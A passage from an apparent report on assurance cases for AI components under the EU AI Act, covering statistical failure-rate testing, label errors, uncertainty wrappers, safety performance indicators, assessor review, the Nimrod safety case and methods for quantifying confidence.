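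The smallest test, 4,600 images with no misses allowed, is also hard to pass. A stop-sign recogniser with a true miss rate of 0.001, half the target, has only a 1% chance of passing. For an even chance, its miss rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the target. Good components are more likely to pass larger tests, which can allow some misses. With 24,000 images, the testers could accept 24 misses, a measured rate of half the target.

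Engineers need fewer test cases if they have other grounds for confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts with how strongly engineers believe, before road testing, that the system already meets its goal. As a simplified example, suppose they are 90% sure that the recogniser practically never fails, and allow a 10% chance that its failure rate is just above 0.002. They would then need about 3,500 images without a miss, instead of 4,600, to become 99.99% sure.

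The saving is modest, and the 90% needs its own justification. The study suggests basing it on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. Engineers can estimate this better for conventional protection systems than for trained models, which have a shorter record.

### Whether the test resembles the road

Test data must be representative, meaning each kind of case should be as likely in the test as on the road. Testers call the frequencies of real cases an "operational profile". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes matching this profile a condition of sound statistical testing. Companies often have test cases they collected for other reasons, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that these may not follow real frequencies.

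The profile may be uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates it as a range, because a short usage log gives little evidence about rare conditions. If m of M logged cases fall into a condition, the paper puts that condition's share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that expresses prior ignorance. Suppose a log of 1,000 stop signs contains none in fog. With s at 2, fog could still make up to 0.2% of cases. If the recogniser missed half the signs in fog, this alone would add up to 0.001 to its failure probability, which is half the target.

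Customers may also use the same product differently. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) requires an assessment to specify the intended use and what counts as a failure. For the stop-sign recogniser, the failure probability for all of Germany could be right on average but too low for a driver on a foggy coast.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, criticise the common practice of describing a learned component by a single failure probability. They tested an object detector on a public collection of driving images and counted how many of the people in them it found:

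| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure does not show the poor result in fog or that only 22 people appeared there. It looks precise because it comes from almost 25,000 cases. CUBICS estimates reliability separately for each situation and weights the estimates by how often the situations occur. For people, this produced the same average as pooling but about 21 times as much stated uncertainty. An engineer could respond by collecting more images in fog or excluding fog from the target application scope.

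Separate estimates require more data, though. Showing a miss rate of 0.002 in each of eight situations would take at least 8 × 4,600 = 36,800 images. The company also has to know which situation each image belongs to. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the foggy category, the estimate for fog became too optimistic.

The formulas also assume that test cases are independent, but successive camera images are not. Suppose the 100,000 images show only 3,333 different stop signs, 30 times each. In the extreme case, the recogniser either finds a sign in all 30 images or misses it in all 30, so the test contains only 3,333 independent cases. Even if the recogniser found every sign, the upper bound at 99.99% confidence would be about 0.0028, so no result could confirm the target.

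### Wrong labels

People have to label the test images, and they make mistakes. If an annotator takes a faded stop sign for a different sign and the recogniser does the same, the test does not count the miss. Images that confuse people are often hard for models too, so the researchers do not assume that the recogniser performs equally well on wrongly labelled images. They assume that every wrong label hides a miss:

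true miss probability ≤ measured miss probability + e.

With e at 0.001, wrong labels account for half the target, and the recogniser can pass on test results alone only if it has fewer than 64 misses, instead of fewer than 149. If e were 0.002, it could not pass on test results alone even with no observed misses.

For the other three rows of the earlier table, the paper subtracts 0.001 from the permitted p, which leaves 0.0005, 0.0011 and 0.0015. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, in *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, a poster on the same method, use a stricter formula:

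failure probability ≤ p(1 − q − d) + q(1 − r) + e(1 − q).

Here p is the bound measured with the imperfect labels. The formula assumes that the monitor flags none of the misses hidden by wrong labels, so the permitted p is about 0.0007 with runtime detection and 0.0011 with the location check added. This version is easier to defend because testers can measure d only on misses that the labels reveal, and the monitor may be worse at flagging the others.

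Kläs and colleagues argue that a manufacturer should include e in the calculation even if it has corrected as many labels as was reasonably practicable. Citing research by Northcutt and others on label errors in widely used test sets, they say reasonable effort cannot make such errors negligible. The manufacturer can estimate e by having several people label the same images and comparing their answers.

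Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues later worked with the machine maker TRUMPF and the University of York to build software that puts the data claims into practice (*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, 2023). The software records how each piece of evidence was produced and which versions of the data and the model it concerns. In their example, an algorithm finds traffic signs with suspicious labels, which a person then checks. Such an algorithm relies on a model's prediction differing from the label, so it may miss the most dangerous errors, where the model and the annotator made the same mistake.

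### Uncertainty wrappers

The detection rate d depends on how well the component detects its own doubtful answers. Neural networks can output confidence scores, but these usually come without a statistical guarantee. An **uncertainty wrapper** is separate software around the model that estimates the probability of a wrong answer from operating conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. It can also use the car's position to check whether the car is still within the target application scope.

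To build a wrapper, developers use a decision tree to divide the conditions into groups with similar error rates. They then run the model on new data and calculate an upper confidence bound on each group's error rate. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an estimate "dependable" if it is such a bound at a chosen confidence level. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) prefers these estimates for safety uses. Dependable estimates need plenty of data. Even if the model makes no errors on a group's 200 images, the bound is still 3.4% at 99.9% confidence.

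In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested an extended wrapper on traffic signs. They used series of photographs of German signs and added rain, haze, dirt and other defects, in combinations based on weather records and street locations. The model misclassified 7.9% of the images. A majority vote over the images seen so far in a series reduced this to 5.6% on average and 3.7% after ten images.

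The improvement is far smaller than it would be if the errors were independent, in which case the majority answer after ten images would be wrong in fewer than one series in 1,000. But dirt on the lens affects all ten images, and Groß and colleagues found that treating the errors as independent made the estimates badly overconfident. Their wrapper instead uses how many earlier answers agree and how certain each one was.

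For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence. If a car treated all other cases as doubtful, unflagged errors would make up at most 0.659 × 0.0072 ≈ 0.5% of all cases, compared with 5.6% without the wrapper. The wrapper would thus flag about 90% of errors, compared with 30% in the stop-sign example, but the car would have to react to a warning at about a third of signs. The remaining 0.5% is also above the stop-sign target of 0.2%, although it includes every confusion between signs, not just missed stop signs.

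This guarantee depends on calibration data from 392 series of photographs, each of which the researchers reused 28 times with different weather and defects. The images are therefore not fully independent, so they may support less than 99.9% confidence.

A wrapper can always raise d by flagging more answers, but a car that stopped at every warning would soon be unusable. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore measures a monitor's "safety gain" together with its "availability cost". A manufacturer that reports d should also report how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

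*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) takes the conditions to monitor from the hazard analysis and fault trees, which fits more closely with a safety case. It combines these conditions with the uncertainty of the model and its data in a network of conditional probabilities, using an object detector for automated parking as its example. An assessor could then trace each monitored condition back to a hazard, but the monitor would also miss any condition that the hazard analysis overlooked.

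### Estimating use outside the scope

Tests cannot determine q, because it depends on where customers will drive and how roads will change. The researchers suggest combining records from earlier vehicles with estimates from experts, who should be cautious enough to meet the required confidence level. Nobody can check an expert's 99.99% confidence the way they can check a calculation from 100,000 images, so the final figure is less precise than it looks.

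Stricter targets make this worse. An undetected use outside the scope counts as a certain failure, so the probability of such use must not exceed the target. For the robot with a target of one in 20,000, undetected encounters outside its scope would have to occur less than once in 20,000 encounters, or once in 100 working days at 200 encounters a day. An expert could hardly promise this for a hall where visitors come and go, unless the robot reliably detected when an encounter was outside its scope.

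The researchers expect q to rise over time, as new kinds of buildings and road users appear. An assurance case could therefore have an expiry date. Suppose the recogniser has a p of 0.0018 and a d of 0.30, with no location check. It meets the target as long as q stays below about 0.00074. If experts expect q to start at 0.0005 and grow by 0.0001 a year, the manufacturer has to renew its evidence after about two years and five months.

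Software can also look for unfamiliar inputs, for example by comparing recent images statistically with the test images. Developers can measure how often it raises a false alarm within the scope, but not how many out-of-scope cases it finds, since that would require a representative sample of everything outside the scope. The researchers recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence but leaving them out of the calculation.

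They do count the location check, because its effect is easier to estimate, but r still relies on a guess that half of the use outside the scope happens abroad. If the true share were a fifth, the permitted p would be about 0.0023 instead of 0.0025.

### Checking the assumptions after sale

The provider can check these estimates with the monitoring that the AI Act requires after sale. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators with thresholds. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim it checks counts as violated. Adler and Klaes recommend indicators for assumptions about how often certain situations occur, such as the value of q.

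UL 4600 distinguishes "lagging" indicators, which count harm or failures that have already happened, such as cars running a stop sign, from "leading" indicators, which give early warning, such as a rising share of doubtful answers. The standard does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

For q, suppose that the company draws 100,000 stop-sign encounters at random from its fleet's recordings each month. Reviewers check whether each one was within the scope. If q is 0.0005, they should find about 50 that were not. The company could set its thresholds as follows:

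| Encounters outside the scope | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | q is at most 0.0005, at 99.99% confidence |
| 26 to 50 | The best estimate is within the limit, but the data no longer confirm it at 99.99% |
| More than 50 | The best estimate is above the limit |

If the reviewers found 40, the upper bound on q would be about 0.0007. For a recogniser with a p of 0.0021 and a d of 0.30, the failure probability could then be as high as

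0.0021 × 0.70 + 0.0007 ≈ 0.0022,

which is above the target. The top-level claim would no longer have support, even though the best estimate of q was lower than the manufacturer had assumed. The company should therefore treat 26 as the threshold.

The company must not draw its sample from the stop signs that the recogniser reported. If the authorities introduced a new design and the recogniser missed it every time, none of these encounters would enter the sample, and the indicator would look excellent. The company could instead choose encounters from a map of stop signs, as long as somebody keeps it up to date. At five seconds per image, the review would take about 140 hours a month. Satellite positioning could find the trips abroad automatically, but people would still have to look for new signs and unfamiliar street scenes.

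The same sample could help check p and d, because the reviewers would also see which signs the recogniser missed and which misses it flagged. At a miss rate of 0.002, 100,000 encounters would contain about 200 misses, as many as were used for the original estimate of d.

### What a breach should trigger

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, set out what a company has to do for indicators to keep a safety case valid. It must choose suitable indicators, collect breaches reliably, find the cause of each one and respond before anyone is hurt. The response can include:

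- revising the safety case and the indicators themselves
- restricting operation, for instance by lowering the speed or excluding certain areas
- grounding the whole fleet in an extreme case
- changing the software or the training data

The response to a breach of q depends on the cause. If most of the cases come from drivers who live near the French border, the company can switch the function off abroad and recalculate the bound with a higher r. If they come from a new sign design, a location check will not help, so the company would have to collect images of it, retrain the recogniser and test it again. Until then, the cars could slow down at junctions where the map shows a stop sign.

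How quickly the company must act depends on the size of the fleet and the increase in risk. A fleet that encounters a million stop signs a month may produce 2,000 unflagged misses even if the recogniser exactly meets its target. If q doubled to 0.001, up to 500 more could occur each month.

Ratiu and colleagues also consider how the indicators could fail. A claim can be false while its indicator looks normal, and a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. They propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators. One would detect accidents that happened without a warning from any lower-level indicator, another would detect new breaches that arrive before engineers have finished analysing the old ones, and a third would detect breaches that continue after the response. The first can reveal a gap only after an accident, and the researchers had not yet validated the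 proposal.

### Assurance cases that change during operation

In 2022, Adler and Klaes knew of several projects on assurance cases that a computer can read and evaluate during operation, but they considered many of these methods too immature for their proposal. If the stop-sign recogniser had such a case, a computer could use the formula stored in it to recalculate the failure probability whenever new data changed q or d.

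*ACCESS* (2024) demonstrates a simple form of monitoring with an underwater vehicle. One claim in its assurance case is that the data on obstacles lie within a specified range, and software checks this against live sensor readings. This check works without knowing where the obstacles really are, but detecting that a recogniser has missed a stop sign requires a second source of information.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update the confidence in a claim about a detector for traffic cones. Before the simulated drives, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. During a drive, their indicator looks at ten images at a time and counts an image as a violation if the detector misses at least half the nearby cones. From r images without and s images with a violation, the method calculates

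belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Here r is a count of images, not the detection share in the stop-sign calculation. With two violations in ten images, belief is 0.67, and disbelief and uncertainty are 0.17 each. An ordinary statistical update would add these few results to the 2,440 earlier ones and hardly change the estimate. Herd and Heinemann want engineers to notice a violation at once, so their rule also moves some of the belief in the original claim to disbelief. Confidence recovers slowly when there are no violations.

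This makes the figure useful as an alarm, but it no longer estimates how often the detector fails, so a manufacturer should not use it as p in the stop-sign formula. The demonstration also took place in a simulator, where the software knows the position of every cone. On a real road, the manufacturer would need a map, another sensor or human reviewers to find the cones that the detector missed.

The updates can also trigger actions automatically. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. Its safety case consists of machine-readable statements, each with a value, how it was measured and a link to the evidence. When developers add 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate to 8,000 that are 95% accurate, the software calculates a new accuracy of 92%. That figure is correct for the whole collection, but answers will be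 less reliable if most users ask about the new documents.

In this illustrative example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5% after release. The safety policy requires alerting engineers when the measured rate exceeds 3% and restoring the previous version when it exceeds 4%. Each measurement uses a sample of 1,000 answers, so it can exceed 4% by chance even when the true rate is lower. If the true rate were 3.5%, about one sample in six would show more than 4%. The operator could wait for a second high reading before restoring the previous version, but users would keep getting wrong answers in the meantime.

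## How an assessor judges a case, and how cases fail

Failure probabilities and monitoring data support individual claims, but an assessor still has to decide whether the whole argument justifies using the system. Under the AI Act, the assessor may be a notified body or, for internal control, the provider's own staff. Either can check the form of the case, its inferences, its evidence and the remaining objections.

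### Reviewing a one-line case

Suppose a manufacturer submits a very short case for its factory robot: "The person detector is 99% accurate, so the robot is safe."

The assessor first checks the case's structure, because she cannot judge an incomplete case. The top-level claim should name the version of the robot and the type of hall, every claim should lead down to evidence, and the case should list its assumptions. This case does none of that. It also goes straight from a test result to a conclusion. Specialists make the same mistake, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which criticises a published case for advanced AI models. In that case, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

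The assessor next checks the inferences. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish between what a test measured and the useful claim someone wants to draw from it. Here, the test measured how many images the detector got right, which was 9,900 out of 10,000. The useful claim would be about how often it misses people in customers' factories. If only 200 of the images show a person, the detector could have missed 100 of those people and still be 99% accurate.

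The manufacturer therefore has to report the miss rate instead. Even then, the conclusion that the robot is safe needs several more premises:

| Premise | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The test images resemble what the detector will see in customers' halls | Everyone in the images stands upright in good light |
| Under these conditions, the detector misses at most one person in N | The test contains too few people to show this |
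| The robot stops in time when the detector reports a person | The floor is wet or the load is heavy |
| The robot's other dangers are under control | The load falls off when the robot brakes |
| Missing one person in N is an acceptable risk | The robot meets so many people that it would still injure someone every year |

To check whether the list of premises is complete, the assessor can try to imagine a robot that satisfies every premise but is still dangerous. For instance, its detector might find everybody, but only once they are a metre away. The manufacturer must then add a premise about the distance at which the detector recognises people.

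The assessor also has to check whether the evidence can be trusted. She needs to know whether the test report covers the version on sale, whether the developers had already used the test images for training, and who labelled the images and counted the errors. She can ask for the raw results and repeat part of the test.

Genuine evidence may still be insufficient. Suppose the manufacturer explains that the detector found all 200 people and that its 100 errors were false alarms. At 95% confidence, finding all 200 shows only that the detector misses fewer than about 1.5% of people. If each image stands for one encounter, a robot that meets 80 people per shift could still miss about one per shift.

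Finally, the assessor considers the remaining objections. If the authors recorded their doubts as defeaters, she can check whether their answers are convincing, and may find that they have already dealt with some of her own doubts. She should add any that are missing, because the record contains only the doubts the authors thought of. If a doubt is serious, she can ask for a counter-case, which argues that the robot is unsafe.

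The assessor ends the review with a judgement. NCC Group (2024), a security company whose staff include specialists in assurance cases, suggests that the assessor begin the summary with "On the basis of this case and an examination of other relevant documentation" and then state whether they consider the system adequately safe. Bloomfield and Rushby want two judgements, one on how safe the system is and one on the assessor's confidence in that assessment. They also want the assessor to use this "sentencing statement" to tell users why the system is safe and in which environment they may use it. The assessor would have to reject the one-line case because the manufacturer has not shown that the robot is safe, though it may well be.

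### Disagreement between assessors

Two competent assessors could follow all these steps and reach different verdicts. This was one of the main concerns at the ExamAI project's workshop, and Adler and Klaes report that the discussion produced no objective criteria for accepting an assurance case. A prescribed procedure does not solve the problem. For example, the safety case framework from Zenzic, a British organisation for automated driving, sets out how to assess a case but not when to accept it.

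Assurance cases also differ in structure. AMLAS follows the development of a model, while the structure that Adler and Klaes prefer starts with the ALARP claim and the target claim. An assessor used to one structure may consider a sound case that uses the other to be incomplete. When Adler and Klaes wrote in 2022, researchers were examining whether the ALARP and target claims could serve as general criteria for assessment.

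People do not reliably judge the same argument the same way twice. In an experiment by Cyra and Górski, 31 master's students used a five-point scale to rate how strongly the premises of short arguments supported their conclusions. When a student judged the same argument again, the two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. Experienced assessors may be more consistent, but the experiment did not include any.

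Advocates of assurance cases can reply that assessors may agree and still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, point out that a method that always reports "medium confidence" is repeatable but measures nothing. Auditors using a checklist might all agree that a robot conforms, even though the checklist omits the main danger. An assurance case at least lets assessors say exactly where they disagree. If one doubts that the test images resemble real halls, the manufacturer can collect better ones.

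This helps a manufacturer that wants to improve its case, but not one that needs to know in advance whether a product will be approved. Inconsistent verdicts can also weaken protection, because the AI Act lets a provider of a biometric system choose its notified body. The provider may not apply to two at once, but it can pick one with a reputation for leniency.

### Putting a number on confidence

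Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to make verdicts less subjective by calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. The 99.99% confidence in the stop-sign calculation accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. Confidence in a whole argument also has to reflect other doubts, such as whether the engineers found every hazard.

Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods. Five use Bayesian networks, in which an analyst enters probabilities for the evidence and software calculates the probability of each claim. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, which distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. One calculates weighted averages. Where possible, they reproduced the published example and then varied it, keeping the original weights and rules so that defenders could not easily blame an odd result on misuse.

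They found implausible results for nine of the 12 methods. Of the other three, two came without an example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for variation. In one of the nine, the analyst rates from 0 to 1 how sufficient each piece of evidence is, and the method combines the ratings into a figure for the top-level claim. The researchers applied it to a system with 21 hazards:

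| Version of the case | Sufficiency of the top-level claim |
|---|---|
| Reasonable evidence for every hazard | 0.801 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard (0.05 instead of 0.8) | 0.765 |
| Reasonable evidence for every hazard, but a bad record in operation | 0.777 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard, with 19 of the other hazards counted as one | 0.079 |

With 21 hazards listed separately, the method accepts the argument even if the evidence for one of them is very poor, because good evidence for the others makes up for it. Yet a single uncontrolled hazard can kill someone, however well the engineers have dealt with the other 20. If the analyst merges 19 of the hazards into one entry, the method rejects the case, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed.

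Other methods failed in different ways. In one, the researchers reduced confidence in the completeness of the hazard analysis from 99.9% to 0.1%, but confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. Another method would give top marks to a hazard log written by two incompetent engineers if they worked independently, records showed that they attended the hazard workshops, and information about their competence existed.

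The methods also take a lot of work. One requires nine probabilities for every reasoning step, so a case with 300 steps would need 2,700. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for such figures. Few of the papers state how much confidence is enough to approve a system.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that there is "no plausible justification" for basing decisions about critical systems on these methods without strong evidence that the results are trustworthy. They do not claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong. They accept that a method could be better than unaided judgement on average, despite some absurd results, but they want experiments to show it, and the burden of proof lies with those who propose the method.

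A cruder calculation avoids the hiding of weak evidence. NCC Group mentions a "conservative sum of doubts". If an argument has n premises and d₁ to dₙ are the probabilities that each one is false, then

P(all premises are true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ),

whether or not the doubts are related. With four premises at 95% confidence each, the probability that all are true is at least 80%. It also cannot be higher than the probability of the weakest premise, so one premise at 5% limits the result to 5%, however good the others are. But the lower bound soon becomes useless. With 21 premises at 95%, the doubts add up to more than 100%, and the bound is zero. NCC Group recommends such figures for exploring where a case is weak and leaves the verdict to the assessor.

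### Arguing for the desired conclusion

The person who writes an assurance case usually works for the company that wants to sell the product. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification that this encourages confirmation bias, because engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted safety engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead. She also objected that hardly anyone had carefully evaluated whether safety cases work.

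A British military accident shows how badly a safety case can fail. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

The safety case that BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 should have exposed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report, the Nimrod Review. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry.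 QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly.

Checking only the form of the case should have revealed the open hazards, because an open hazard is a claim without support. Nobody with the authority to stop the process insisted on this check.

Defenders of safety cases can correctly reply that people who already believe an aircraft is safe will fill in a checklist carelessly too. But this only partly answers Leveson. Whoever writes an argument chooses what to include, so they can leave out an inconvenient hazard more easily than someone filling in a checklist, who has to report facts that others have asked for.

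Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would direct attention to what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already taken. They see a risk of this in safety cases for advanced AI models, because much of the work on those cases deals with the finished model. In aerospace, they say, a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and not just because it passed its test flights.

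The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm how developers think and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks from the start of development. For example, a robot manufacturer that began its case early could discover the problem with insulated jackets before it chose an infrared camera.

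Independent review is the usual remedy for bias, but it helps only if the reviewer has enough time, reads the evidence and can refuse approval without losing the next contract. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still failed. A notified body has legal duties of independence, but the provider chooses it and pays its fees.

Assurance 2.0 adds defeaters and counter-cases, and requires the argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that nobody can conceive of new information that would change the verdict. An honest assessor could rarely say this about a trained model, because the next unfamiliar input might change her mind. The requirement is more useful as a reason to keep looking for objections. A counter-case comes closest to meeting Leveson's demand if a separate team writes it and gets credit for the faults it finds. Bloomfield and Rushby base their advice on long experience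 with critical systems rather than on experiments, so it is uncertain how much these techniques reduce bias.

### Looking in the wrong place

Even a sceptical assessor may focus on the wrong part of a case. Bloomfield and Rushby list three ways the assurance of AI might go wrong: it may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it addresses, or fail to explain its claims to the public and others concerned.

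Their main evidence about wrong risks comes from aviation. They report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to check properly that the system met its safety requirements, and they trace the software-related failures to the requirements themselves. For example, the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX had not dealt adequately with the failure of a single sensor before the aircraft's two crashes. This suggests that an assessor of the factory robot should spend at least as much time on the list of hazards as on the test report, because even a detector that meets its target perfectly cannot help if nobody considered that the robot might push a shelf onto someone.

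Companies also tend to define the "system" too narrowly, as the algorithm rather than everything that delivers the service, including the people. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the American aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software on its own, because software is safe or dangerous only in a particular aircraft. A certificate for a person detector alone would be weak for the same reason, since the danger depends on the robot's speed and the hall.

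The methods of checking learned software are also weak. Engineers seldom understand in detail how a model reaches its results, so they have to rely on random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the resulting confidence "very low", though they were writing mainly about large general-purpose models, whose later uses are unknown. The criticism applies less to a detector with a defined scope, because testers can draw a representative sample and calculate a bound on the failure rate, as in the stop-sign example. But sampling cannot practically demonstrate the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ per hour that critical aircraft functions require.

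Bloomfield and Rushby compare addressing a weakness only by adjusting the model to having a fox guard the henhouse. They prefer a "guard", a separate, simpler component that monitors the model and that engineers can check thoroughly. The robot's manufacturer could also add a second detector of a different design. This would probably make the robot safer, but both detectors may miss the same person. The assessor could not easily work out how much safer the robot had become, so her confidence would rise less than its safety.

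Assurance can also fail if the people who need the result never receive it. A robot's assurance case may run to hundreds of pages and include, somewhere, the fact that the camera can't detect workers in insulated jackets. This warning has to be in the instructions for the factory manager, who can enforce a rule against wearing them.

### Experts, secrets, cost and responsibility

Few people are qualified to do such a review. Adler and Klaes report shortages of experts in safety engineering and in data science, and call people with a rich background in both "extremely rare". A notified body could form a mixed team, but the team members would have to question each other's assumptions. A data scientist might not ask whether a falling load could injure someone, while a safety engineer might not notice that the test images come from the same hall as the training images.

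Adler and Klaes therefore want guidance on what an assurance case for autonomous machinery should look like. This would help less experienced assessors and might also make their verdicts more consistent. But writing the guidance is a research task, and manufacturers, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities all have to find the result acceptable.

Suppliers' trade secrets add to the difficulty. A supplier could show its full argument to the notified body in confidence and give the manufacturer only the guarantees and conditions. But the notified body may know less about the customers' factories than the manufacturer does, so the supplier and the manufacturer would still have to discuss conditions such as clothing in detail.

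Assurance cases can also cost more than checklists. Adler and Klaes argue that they can still be cost-efficient because engineers can concentrate on measures that contribute to safety. A manufacturer of an unusual robot might save money by leaving out measures that a checklist would require but that would not make its product safer. Adler and Klaes give no figures, so a company cannot tell from their account when an assurance case becomes cheaper than a checklist.

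An assessor who accepts an argument also takes on more responsibility. If a certified robot injures someone, an assessor who worked from a standard can claim responsibility only for checking compliance, not for the robot's safety. This defence is much weaker if the assessor accepted a case whose top-level claim is that the robot is acceptably safe. The same applies to any complex system, with or without AI.

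Some notified bodies might therefore charge more or refuse unusual products. The greater responsibility could benefit the public, because it gives the assessor a reason to read the argument closely. Under the AI Act, a notified body still certifies conformity with legal requirements rather than safety in general. But if the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and no standard defines it, the notified body has to judge whether the level is good enough, so it can hardly claim to have checked only compliance.

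### The capacity of notified bodies

Notified bodies for the AI Act are only beginning to appear. In March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that it was the first certification body to be accredited for biometric AI under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council granted the accreditation, which covers remote biometric systems, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Accreditation confirms that an organisation is competent, but a member state must still designate the organisation as a notified body before it can issue certificates under the Act.

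National conformity assessment frameworks were late too, which was one reason for the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026). Neither its recitals nor DEKRA's announcement gives the number of notified bodies member states have designated under the Act. If the first accreditation for biometrics came only in March 2026, that field probably still has few. The deadlines do not depend on how many there are. Legal 500 stresses that the legislators chose fixed dates and advises companies not to count on a further extension.

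Medical devices show what a shortage can look like. Many of the notified bodies that assess them will at first also assess the AI inside them. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), an October press release, reports 51 active notified bodies for medical devices and an estimated 15,000 or more applications waiting. It also cites a Commission survey in which 71% of notified bodies said a product certificate takes more than 13 months. Conformo.ai sells software meant to shorten this time, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious.

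According to the same press release, assessing a technical file may take six to ten weeks of a reviewer's time, and the notified body spends most of the remaining months waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. An assurance case could lead to more questions, because every doubtful inference needs an explanation. From 25 February 2027, these assessments will have binding time limits, which a notified body may pause for questions only a limited number of times. A manufacturer of a medical AI system would then have good reason to submit a complete argument at the start. If the argument is unclear, the assessor may have to choose between refusing the certificate and approving a case she does not fully understand.

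### Evidence that assurance cases work

For a NASA-sponsored report published in 2017, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners to examine whether assurance cases deliver what their advocates promise. They sorted the claimed benefits into seven groups and collected evidence for and against each. Such a survey shows why practitioners value the method, but it cannot establish whether products with assurance cases injure fewer people.

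Experiments are rare and deal with narrower questions. The study with 31 students also tested a method for calculating confidence. Its results typically differed from the students' judgements by 0.66 to 1.10 points on the five-point scale, about as much as the students were inconsistent with themselves. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging but note that Cyra and Górski had used the same data to set up and test the method.

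Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts on whether another method would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, but nobody checked whether it did. Four experts strongly agreed that it would, nine agreed and eight were neutral. They had watched a presentation about the method beforehand, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Comparing accident rates would be more informative, but serious accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. Countries and industries also differ in much more than their use of safety cases. British offshore regulation, for instance, changed in several other ways after the Piper Alpha disaster. Assurance cases are not always necessary, since civil aviation has traditionally relied on detailed software guidelines and has an excellent safety record. However, it achieved that record with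 programs that engineers could read.

Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for methods of measuring confidence. Different people who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also produce similar results. And systems that receive high confidence should later have fewer accidents.

Researchers could test the review itself more quickly by planting known flaws in the documents for a robot, such as a missing hazard or test images from the wrong type of hall. Half the assessors, chosen at random, would receive an assurance case, and the other half would receive a completed checklist with the same evidence. The researchers would record how many flaws each group found, how many false objections it raised and how long it took. The experiment would show whether assurance cases help assessors distinguish safe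 systems from dangerous ones, though it would not prove that they prevent accidents.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

If experts are scarce, language models could do some of the writing and checking. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could fill in argument patterns. The models produced cases that followed the patterns, but they misunderstood some of the relationships between elements and did less well than human experts. The paper recommends that people and models work together. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model could write a case today.

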